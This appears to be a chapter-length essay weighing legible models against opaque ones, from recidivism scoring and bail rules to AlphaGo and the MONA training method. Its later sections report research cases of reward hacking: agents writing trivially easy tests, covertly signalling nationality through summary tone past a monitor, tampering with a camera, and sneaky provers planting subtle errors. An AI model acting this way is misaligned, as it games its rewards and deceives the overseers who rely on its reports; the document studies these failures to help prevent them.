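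Resemblance to people is also a poor guide to legibility. A language model writes much as people do, but nobody can follow its calculations. Gigerenzer presents his psychological AI as a way to design transparent algorithms. One of his examples takes the finding that people remember less precise numbers better and applies it to predicting recidivism (reoffending). Rounded numbers do make a rule easier to use, but they would do so even if the designer didn't know about the memory research.

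### The case for legible models

Computer scientists usually call legible models interpretable. Their best-known advocate is Cynthia Rudin of Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy always requires a model people cannot understand. She argues that when the data are tables of meaningful facts, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, complex methods often predict no better than much simpler ones.

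She is equally critical of the usual alternative, keeping the complex model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, nobody would need the original. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about the other 10%. Even when the predictions match, the two models may reach them in different ways. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race had an effect in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

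Short rules also give clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of these forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with about 3% of forms with three entries.

Legibility can improve accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York from messy records dating back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The power engineers could see what the simple models' predictions depended on, and their comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Correcting these helped more than changing the algorithm. This gain depended on having people who knew the subject examine the models.

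### The Rashomon set

In Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, four people give different accounts of the same crime. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the title in 2001 for the common situation in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in some class for which:

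error(f) ≤ error(best model) + θ

Both errors are measured on the training data, and θ is a small tolerance that the analyst chooses. They use the set to explain why accurate models are often available in simple form:

1. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, much as a straight line can approximate a gentle curve.
2. Suppose the Rashomon set is so large that it contains some complex model together with everything within δ of it.
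3. The simple model near that complex one must then be in the set too, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, it contains several simple models.

The set of accurate models is hard to measure directly, but there is an easy way to tell whether it is likely to be large. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms, such as a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. If they perform about equally well, a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. Semenova and colleagues also examined 52 public data sets, letting decision trees grow deeper or polynomials rise in degree. In all 52, the training error first fell and then levelled off, while accurate models became a smaller share of those available. The point where the error levelled off was often a good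 place to stop adding complexity.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that noise enlarges the set of models that perform about equally well. Two people with the same age and record may behave differently after release, so no model can predict both correctly from those facts. If a model is 68% accurate on a test of 1,000 such people, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell good models apart. Analysts respond to noise by choosing from simpler models, many of which perform about equally well. By contrast, there is little randomness in whether a given photograph contains a chair. Rudin classes images and language as problems with little noise, and accepts that very complex networks dominate there.

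She adds that such networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. That claim now looks too strong, because the pretrained network TabPFN-3 predicted losses much better than linear regression did in the loan tests described earlier. But linear regression is weaker than the small models Rudin has in mind, such as the generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each cue. A curve can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then leveling off, which a straight line can't do.

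The argument also shows only that a simple model exists. Finding it can take heavy computation. Rudin's group often searches for the model that minimizes:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Breiman gave decision trees an "A+" for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was judging CART, his own program from 1984, which picks one split at a time without searching for the best whole tree. Modern programs can find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

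A 2018 credit-risk contest illustrates her point. The organizers, who included the credit-scoring company FICO, asked entrants to build a black-box model and then explain it. An additive model won a prize although it needed no separate explanation, and legible models predicted as well as the others. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) shows a single decision tree for the same data that is correct about 72% of the time, which is comparable to the accuracy of boosted trees and deep learning.

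### Predicting who will be arrested again

Recidivism is the field's standard test. A program called CORELS searched for the best short list of rules on data from Broward County, Florida, and produced this one:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
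4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list makes correct predictions and false alarms at about the same rates as COMPAS. But COMPAS is easy to match. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, COMPAS was right 65% of the time on the Broward County data, while people recruited for the study were right 64% of the time when they learned the outcome after each case and 62% when they didn't. A logistic regression was right 68% of the time.

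*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compares legible models with stronger competitors. The table shows some of its results for models trained on the Broward County data to predict reoffending within two years. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to someone who reoffends than to someone who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5. XGBoost, like a random forest, combines many decision trees. The "additive stumps" model adds up points for passing thresholds such as a certain age, and RiskSLIM allows only a few small whole-number points.

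| Type of offence | Random forest | XGBoost | Additive stumps | RiskSLIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.619 | 0.617 | 0.608 | 0.568 |
| Violent | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.652 | 0.629 |
| Drug | 0.614 | 0.637 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| Property | 0.668 | 0.674 | 0.659 | 0.639 |

The additive model stays within about 0.015 of the best score in every row. RiskSLIM, whose rules are the easiest to use, scores about 0.05 below the best in the first row. So legible models were nearly as accurate here, though the shortest ones sometimes were not. None of the methods predicts well, which fits Rudin's view that noise makes their accuracy similar.

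### Bail rules that fit on a card

In many American courts, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the defendant until trial or to set bail, which many defendants can't pay. Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020), in *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, describe a way to build scoring rules for such decisions:

1. Select a few cues, adding the most useful one at each step.
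2. Fit a logistic regression to those cues, with a penalty on large weights.
3. Rescale the weights so that the largest is, say, 3, and round each to a whole number.

Weights of 1.2, 0.5 and −0.3 would become 3, 1 and −1. Rounding usually reduces accuracy only slightly, for the same reason that Dawes's equal weights worked. If those three cues are unrelated and vary equally, the rounded and unrounded totals have a correlation of 0.99.

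Jung and colleagues tested the method on 21 public data sets with between 178 and 41,188 cases. Rules with at most five cues had an average AUC of 87%, about the same as logistic regression with every cue, while random forests with every cue reached 92%. The researchers describe the gap as smaller than one might have thought, but it means that, out of every 100 pairs of one positive and one negative case, the simple rules put an average of 13 in the wrong order and the forests only eight. The researchers left out tasks such as recognizing images because they wanted problems that people could plausibly learn to solve from the cues.

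The paper's short rules averaged 86% accuracy, as did those of SLIM, a program that spends up to six hours searching for the best whole-number weights. Finding a good short rule therefore does not always require heavy optimization.

From over 100,000 bail cases, they estimated that judges who followed a simple rule could detain a third fewer defendants while more people appeared in court. In an earlier version of the study, *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), a rule that used only age and missed court dates nearly matched a random forest with 64 cues. The estimated benefit is less certain than the accuracy figures, because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. The researchers had to estimate this, and then tested how far facts missing from the records could change the result. They also compared the rule with unaided judges, so the benefit gives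 little indication of what a more complex model would achieve.

Courts already use scores of this kind. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) describes the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up whole-number points to rate the risks that a defendant will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. The weights are public, so a defendant can recalculate his own score, which he can't do with COMPAS.

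### Images and language

A model can't recognize a chair by tallying pixels, because moving the chair slightly changes many of them without changing the right answer. Rudin agrees that counting cues makes no sense for images and proposes another kind of legibility. Her colleagues built networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with stored examples, such as the typical head or throat of a sparrow. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were based on. A birdwatcher can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But a deep network still calculates the similarity, so she can't tell why two throats get a high similarity score.

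*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to text. Two training runs can produce equally good language models that work differently inside, so even a faithful explanation of one may not apply to the other. The paper cites work by Brunet and colleagues in which models with nearly identical accuracy had opposite explanations of whether a cue raised or lowered a prediction. Its approach fixes in advance which concepts the model can use and how to calculate each concept's contribution to an output. Different runs still end with different parameters, but people can read them in the same way. This makes some of the model's workings visible, but it doesn't turn them into a rule that a person could follow.

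The existence of many good models also limits what people can learn from a legible one. Readers can see how the three-rule list for recidivism produces a prediction, but they can't conclude from it that being 20 years old causes crime, since equally accurate lists may use other facts.

### When simplifying hurts accuracy and equity

In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that simplifying a rule also sacrifices some fairness, although many people hope simple rules will be fairer because outsiders can inspect them. In their model, a college ranks applicants by features that determine how well they will do. Group membership makes no difference once the features are known, but fewer members of group D have the features that lead to high performance, because of past disadvantage. A simple rule uses some features, ignores the others, and gives all applicants who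 match on the features it uses the same average score. Efficiency is the average quality of the admitted students, and equity is the share of them who come from group D.

According to the theorem, every such rule can be replaced by a more complex one that is at least as efficient and equitable, however many applicants the college admits. For at least one number of admitted applicants, the more complex rule is strictly better on both measures.

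Suppose 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group D, have the same grades. Sixty of the A applicants and 40 of the D applicants wrote strong essays. Applicants with strong essays have a quality of 10, and the rest have a quality of 6. The college has 100 places.

| How the college chooses | Average quality | Share from group D |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores essays and draws lots | 8.0 | 50% |
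| Admits D applicants with strong essays, then draws lots | 8.5 | 62.5% |
| Ignores essays but looks at group | 8.4 | 0% |
| Admits everyone with a strong essay | 10.0 | 40% |

The second row improves on the first in both respects, as the theorem implies. The third row illustrates their other result. A college that reads the essays has no reason to consider group membership. Once it stops reading them, the average A applicant looks better than the average D applicant (8.4 against 7.6), so a college that cares only about quality gains by discriminating against D applicants.

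The last row shows that the most accurate rule admits fewer people from group D than drawing lots does. The theorem guarantees that some complex rule is better on both measures, but a complex model trained for accuracy may not be.

The theorem also assumes that the college knows the true average quality of every kind of applicant. Someone learning from a small sample has to estimate those averages, and the estimates get noisier as she divides applicants more finely. The theorem therefore leaves out the variance that gives simple rules their advantage. It also sets no minimum on the improvement, which could be tiny. As Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge, it applies to one definition of simplicity. That definition covers decision trees and rules that drop cues, but not the bail scores, because a score treats people with the same total alike even if they reached it in different ways.

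### What a legibility requirement would keep

Requiring models that people can follow would keep some practical advantages of heuristics. If such a model is also short, it needs few inputs and people can apply it without a computer. Experts can use a model they can follow to find faults in the data, as the New York engineers did, although that example doesn't show how often people catch such faults.

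Requiring legibility would not ensure low variance, which was the main reason simple rules predicted well from small samples. Google's engineers had 50 million search queries to choose from, which can form about 2 × 10²² tallies of three queries. Each tally would be easy to follow, but the one that best fitted a few years of flu data would probably do so by chance. Premise 2 assumes that legible strategies are simple in the way that lowers variance, but they need not be. Testing on new cases protects against this problem more directly than requiring legibility does.

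A legibility requirement also wouldn't help a rule adapt. Repeating last year's flu figure and repeating last week's are equally clear rules, but only the second adapted. A legible rule can pursue the wrong target, too. The artificial teacher's learned policy of saying nothing was easy to describe, but it pursued the wrong target.

Premise 4 is therefore most plausible for noisy tables of meaningful cues, where legible models often come within a few points of the best model and sometimes match it. It has little support for language and images, where much of the most capable AI now works. Rudin proposes a mandate that allows for this limit by banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions only when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. By definition, this rule would not reduce accuracy. It would be hard to enforce, because failing to find a legible model doesn't prove that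 there is none, and a company that sells a secret model has little reason to look for one. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce black boxes to report how accurate legible methods are on the same task.

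## Limiting agents to strategies people understand

On noisy tabular data, legible models were often nearly as accurate as the best ones, so requiring them would have sacrificed little accuracy. Agents that plan over many steps are a harder test of premise 5, that a legibility requirement protects more than it sacrifices. These agents can find many plans that nobody understands, and some may be much better or much worse than anything a person would try.

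Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, which teaches them to get as much reward as possible over the whole task. Training can therefore reinforce an early action that leads to reward only many steps later, even if no one can see why it works.

### Go without human games

In March 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, four games to one. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game, which looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized it as brilliant only after the game. The program had first learned to predict human experts' moves, then improved by playing against itself.

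A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and the rules of the game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it taught itself:

1. A neural network looks at the board and gives each move a probability. It also estimates who will win.
2. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulations. The search usually picks a stronger move than the network would by itself.
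3. After the game, training adjusts the network so that it better predicts the moves the search preferred and the actual winner.
4. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. A larger AlphaGo Zero then trained for 40 days. The table gives the programs' Elo ratings from a tournament between them. A lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games.

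| Program | Learned from human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | No | 5,185 |

The 100–0 result exaggerates the harm of training on human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than AlphaGo Lee. AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison because it used the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and relied on some board features chosen by its engineers. After beating leading professionals 60–0 online, it lost to AlphaGo Zero 89–11.

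Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design only to imitate human players. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught player beat it within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, write that the program was strong because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

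Human strategy was a handicap in Go because the program's goal was specified exactly. The rules define winning completely, so a strategy that wins more games is better, and the score leaves out no hidden harm. Ruling out some strategies therefore can't improve the best one available and may make it worse. Human games can still help a beginner, much as a prior helps someone with a small sample, but a program that plays 29 million games against itself soon has better evidence.

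A rule requiring experts to understand each move in advance would probably have excluded AlphaGo's Move 37 without preventing any harm. Experts understood the move afterwards, so a rule that accepted later explanations would have allowed it. Waiting for an explanation is safe in Go because a bad move can only lose a game, but an agent that runs a chemical plant may do damage before anyone works out what it was trying to do.

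### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the history of Go is typical. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". One of its examples is Deep Blue's victory at chess, which relied on massive search. Researchers like to build in what people know about a problem, and this often helps in the short run. But the price of computation keeps falling, and methods full of human knowledge tend to be too complicated to make good use of the extra computation. If Sutton is right, agents limited to strategies people understand will fall further behind unrestricted agents every year.

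The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in an essay called *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human ingenuity had shifted to designing networks and preparing data. The standard networks for recognizing images, for example, work well partly because their designers built in the fact that an object is the same object wherever it appears in the picture.

AlphaGo Zero partly supports Brooks. Silver and colleagues list the human knowledge it used, including the rules, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that a position keeps its value when rotated or reflected. When they compared network designs on the same set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more. The combined gain from these human design choices was nearly four times the Elo gap between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master.

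However, this knowledge was about how to design the learner, not how to play well. The learner found the strategy itself. Requiring that people understand the strategy would restrict the part of the system where Go players' knowledge turned out to be least useful.

Sutton's argument is also weaker where computation cannot produce more experience. A Go program can play another million games, but an investor with 120 months of market data cannot generate another century of it. Success at chess and Go also does not show what happens when a powerful method is used to optimize a badly chosen goal.

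### Diplomacy and human partners

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players fight over Europe and all move at once. A player rarely gets far without allies. In the "no-press" version, the players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

An agent that has trained only with copies of itself may learn signals that few people recognize. Suppose a player can offer an alliance in two ways, and an offer earns 10 points if the other player recognizes it. Copies that train together may settle on either. If 95% of people recognize only the first and 5% recognize the second, an agent that has settled on the second earns 10 points per offer with its copies but an average of 0.5 with people.

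Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta ran into this problem in 2021 with DORA, an agent that learned to play Diplomacy without any human games. DORA was superhuman in a two-player variant, but in the full game its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human play.

The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent called Diplodocus to maximize:

expected score − λ × KL(agent's policy ‖ policy imitating people)

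This penalty has the same form as the one that keeps a language model close to its reference policy. A larger λ keeps the agent closer to human play. The human-like policy also helped the agent predict what other players would do. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games.

Staying near human play helped in Diplomacy because the other players' habits were part of the problem the agent had to solve. It could help a self-driving car among human drivers for the same reason. The benefit in Diplomacy did not come from preventing reward hacking, since the score was correct, as it was in Go. This reasoning supports resemblance to human behaviour but not legibility, because nobody could follow how Diplodocus chose its moves.

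### One step at a time, with approval

In most work outside games, the reward is only a proxy for what people want. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose a way to train agents for such work that deliberately gives up strategies like Move 37. They call it MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

MONA is meant to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, at least two of which are needed together and achieve nothing on their own. These are hard to catch because each step can look harmless and an early step can weaken the checks on later ones. The researchers picture the strategies that human experts understand as lit by a spotlight. Most oversight research aims to widen the spotlight, whereas MONA is designed to keep the agent inside it.

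The method is easiest to see as a change in what the agent maximizes when it chooses an action:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected total of later rewards
- One-step optimization: reward now
- MONA: reward now + approval

An ordinary agent learns to set up later rewards. A one-step agent does not, so it learns neither hacks that are rewarded later nor useful preparation. The approval term encourages preparation by rewarding each action according to an overseer's forecast of how much it will help with the rest of the task. For example, tidying data brings no immediate reward, but the agent gets approval for it if the overseer can see what the tidying is for.

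Suppose the agent could discover a trick that needs three steps. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the third step reinforces the first two. Under MONA, the first step gets a higher reward only if it looks useful to the overseer. The overseer doesn't have to know that the trick exists.

In MONA, the overseer must not base her approval on an action's actual results, because rewarding those would turn the method back into ordinary reinforcement learning. In the safest version, she asks whether the action would help her finish the task herself, which limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect that it will often be better for her to judge how useful the action would be if the agent continued the task, since judging a plan is easier than producing one.

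This is less restrictive than imitation. The researchers prove that if the approval correctly forecasts how well an expert would do from each point on, the trained agent does at least as well as that expert. If it correctly forecasts the results of the best possible strategy, the agent finds such a strategy.

### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues tried MONA on a programming task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. The agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to solve it. A separate copy of the model rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The agent then earned a reward for the share of its own tests that its program passed, and this reward counted ten times as much as the rating. The experiment used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation.

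After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing tests that were correct but far too easy, and programs that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on good tests that it had not written. The MONA agent kept improving. The researchers used the same ratings and rewards for both agents and trained each kind ten times, with similar results. However, they told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at such problems for training to improve it.

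In a second task, the agent had to summarize loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher by conveying nationality through the tone of its summaries, which the monitoring model hardly detected. The MONA agent scored about 0.4.

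The hack came back when the researchers based approval on results. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model and approved the summary if the copy then made the "correct" decision. The agent learned to steer the copy toward that decision through the summary's tone. Asking better forecasters for approval can cause a similar problem. Traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and forecast a high reward without disclosing that it would come from a hack.

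The third task took place on a four-by-four grid. The agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 points for each move. The designers wanted it to push in one box, after which a camera would end the episode. The agent could score twice by interfering with the camera. Ordinary agents usually learned this hack, but MONA agents almost never did. An agent that already used the hack unlearned it when the researchers trained it further with MONA.

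They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. A longer horizon made the hack more common, but an agent with unreliable approval needed a longer horizon to do the job at all. Even with very unreliable approval, the agent did good work without hacking at some horizons.

Looking further ahead doesn't always earn an agent more reward, either. Farquhar and colleagues describe a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead scores −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce these scores. The first path's total is higher after one step, lower after two, and much higher after three.

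### What MONA gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with MONA "almost by definition" earns less reward than one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and would have great difficulty finding a move like Move 37. The method keeps agents from learning strategies that nobody understands, whether those strategies are harmful or excellent.

They therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025. Those systems could do only limited harm, and developers could usually notice a reward hack and correct the reward. The researchers recommended better monitoring first, except where even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable, because training an agent against a weak monitor can teach it to evade the monitor.

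MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step, such as telling a user what he wants to hear, so each step has to be small enough for people to judge. The more an agent can do in one step, the shorter the steps must be. The agent may still try to make its actions look better than they are, since that earns approval.

MONA is thus weaker than a true legibility requirement. The overseer has to expect each action to be useful, but she may expect this for a bad reason, without understanding the strategy well enough to find its errors.

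### A learned overseer

In the camera task, the researchers knew exactly what behaviour they intended, so they computed the best strategy for the goal they really had in mind and used its forecasts as approval. Nobody could do this for a task whose goal is hard to define.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced these exact forecasts with learned ones. One simple model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the difference between the two. The table shows how often agents did what the designers wanted. The first two rows come from data Google DeepMind released, and the third from Heath's best run with learned approval.

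| Training | Reward hack | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The learned overseer prevented the hack, but the agent mostly failed at the task. Heath points out that an agent too incompetent to push one box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat with two. Training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought back the hack. The result is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, and it does not show how much of the performance loss is permanent.

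Judging an agent's steps is difficult for much better models too. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to check other models' work step by step. It scored 85.2 out of 100 on a benchmark that tests finding the first mistake in mathematical solutions. On a benchmark of agents that search the web and use tools, it identified the first error in only 49.1% of runs, up from 43.7% before training. The two scores are calculated differently, but the gap is large. In mathematics a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, whereas an agent can recover from a bad step or fail after a series of reasonable ones.

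### When rewards for steps preserve the best outcome

Even a perfectly accurate judge of steps can mislead an agent if the rewards add up in the wrong way. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, give an exact condition for avoiding this. At every point the agent might reach:

best actions by total step reward ⊆ best actions by final outcome

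The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second. The numerical rewards may differ from the value of the outcome, as long as no action that leads to a worse outcome ever receives the highest reward, even in a tie.

Suppose an agent has two steps to fix a program, and ten reliable tests that somebody else wrote will decide how well it did. It can patch the program at once, which makes six tests pass, and a second patch brings the total to seven. Or it can use the first step to find the cause of the fault. No tests pass yet, but after the second step all ten do. Four ways of rewarding it give these totals:

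| Reward | Patch at once | Find the cause first | Agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed at the end | 7 | 10 | Finding the cause |
| Tests gained by the first step only | 6 | 0 | Patching |
| Tests gained by each step, added up | 6 + 1 = 7 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Finding the cause |
| Tests passing after each step, added up | 6 + 7 = 13 | 0 + 10 = 10 | Patching |

The second and fourth rows break the condition, although every number in them is accurate. In the second row, the agent ignores the future, and in the fourth, it considers both steps but gets credit twice for the six tests that passed early. The third row is safe because the gains always add up to the final result. This is potential-based shaping, which rewards changes in a running score so that the intermediate values cancel out.

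Wu and colleagues trained small networks to choose among tools for finding a hidden answer, a task simple enough for them to calculate the best strategy. Networks rewarded only for the final outcome behaved most like that strategy, while networks rewarded for each step's immediate progress behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. The researchers then gave each step increasing credit for later progress, using a factor from 0 to 1. The networks switched from resembling the short-sighted rule to resembling the best strategy when the factor was between 0.5 and 0.7. Once the factor reached a point between 0.90 and 0.95, the rewards no longer broke the condition in any of the situations tested. A small language model that read plain-English descriptions of the tools also showed these two kinds of behaviour when trained with outcome rewards and one-step rewards.

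In the programming example, MONA's approval can correct the one-step reward. If the overseer correctly forecasts that finding the cause will lead to ten more passing tests and patching to one more, finding the cause scores 0 + 10 and patching scores 6 + 1, so the agent finds the cause. If she doesn't see the point of the investigation and forecasts only five, the agent patches and ends up with three fewer passing tests. It loses the better strategy because the overseer doesn't understand it, as would happen with Move 37.

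The condition is desirable only when the final outcome is the right thing to reward. In the camera task, the hack earned a higher final score because two boxes earned more than one. Step rewards that met the condition would have preserved the hack. MONA works there because it breaks the condition, which is also why it would be a poor way to learn Go.

### Fixed workflows for language-model agents

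Developers can also restrict language-model agents without changing their training, by writing down the steps in advance. *CB-Orchestrator* (2026) distinguishes agentic workflows, which divide a task into a structured sequence of model calls and tool uses, from autonomous agents, which choose each action based on the results so far.

*A Deterministic Agentic Workflow for HS Tariff Classification* (2026) uses a fixed workflow to assign customs codes under the international system for classifying traded goods. It makes the usual argument that when the stages of a task are stable and known in advance, a fixed sequence varies less from run to run, is easier to debug and makes costs easier to control. This argument resembles the case for simple rules on small samples, and it depends on the designer having chosen suitable stages. *Beyond Generalist LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that more autonomous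 systems are difficult to trace and control, and that specialist workflows for narrow tasks have received too little attention.

*FlowBank* (2026) cites a series of methods as evidence that language models perform substantially better with an explicit workflow. However, it compares workflows with a single prompt and reply. A model that can plan, use tools and correct itself is a much stronger baseline, and the comparison doesn't show that a human-designed sequence would beat the steps such a model would choose.

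A fixed sequence of steps can hold an agent back when tasks vary. Wu and colleagues deliberately changed the cost and reliability of the tools between episodes so that no fixed script could match the best strategy, but many real tasks share this property. An agent repairing software may discover halfway through that the fault is in a different program, and a fixed workflow can handle this only if its designer foresaw it.

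Writing good workflows by hand also takes expertise, which *BayesFlow* (2026) calls a significant bottleneck. Researchers have therefore begun to replace human design with search, as Sutton would expect. *BayesFlow* describes a 2025 method by Nie and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to design workflows for stronger models. It reports that this method outperformed methods without such training. *FlowBank* prepares a set of workflows in advance and learns which to use for each request.

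A workflow found by search can still be a list of steps that people can read, like the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centres. Requiring readable workflows would therefore sacrifice less performance than requiring human-designed ones. But a language model carries out each step, so people can follow only the order of the steps. A customs officer could see that the system identified a product's material before choosing its code, without knowing why the model mistook a coated fabric for plastic.

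## Training language models to give checkable answers

Developers can train a language model that carries out a step of a workflow to write out its working in a form others can check. Several groups have measured how much this training reduces performance. Their results are the most direct evidence on premise 5, though most come from mathematics, science and logic questions with known answers.

### Completeness and soundness

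Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, call an output legible if a reader can understand it well enough to spot any errors. They mean the written solution, not the way the model found it, so their work is about checkable answers more than legible strategies. Their experiments at OpenAI used a prover, which writes solutions to problems, and a verifier, which judges whether they are correct. A prover's solutions are checkable if two conditions hold:

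- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

Let h(x) be the prover's solution to problem x. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts it and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

completeness: c(x, h(x)) = v(x, h(x)) = 1 for every x

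soundness: if c(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0, for every x and every z that such a prover could write

Completeness and soundness are both necessary. If the prover is always right, a verifier that accepts everything satisfies completeness, but it would also accept wrong answers from a worse prover. A verifier that rejects everything satisfies soundness but never accepts a correct answer.

Real models don't meet either condition perfectly, so Kirchner and colleagues looked for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most of the prover's correct solutions and withstands a limited set of attempts to fool it.

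### The prover-verifier game

The researchers trained both models on grade-school word problems. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training computation. A single model played two provers, and its instructions told it whether to be "helpful" or "sneaky". Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its examples came from the original prover and, in later rounds, from the provers of earlier rounds too.
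2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning to convince that verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role.

Both models then went back to their original parameters, and the next round began with the new solutions added to the verifier's examples.

The prover's reward depended on s, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score it gave to solutions to the same problem in the same role.

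| Solution | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful role, s above zero | s | −s |
| Sneaky role, s above zero | −s | s |
| Either role, s zero or below | −1 | −1 |

These rewards put persuasion ahead of correctness. A helpful prover loses one point for a correct solution that the verifier finds unconvincing, but only 0.3 points for a wrong one that the verifier scores 0.3 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training with it worked less well. They suspect that the two provers developed different styles, which let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

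The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In one late example, two flatmates share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. The solution's only error is to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

The verifier also improved. New sneaky provers, trained separately, generally needed more training to fool verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to fool. But a verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computation made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

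### Checking a solution in 45 seconds

The verifier stood in for people, so the researchers also tested 75 people. Each had 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, and together they made about 16,000 judgments.

Some of the solutions came from a prover trained only for correctness. As training went on, it solved each problem in several ways, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People took longer to judge these solutions and made more mistakes. The decline was worst on problems the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

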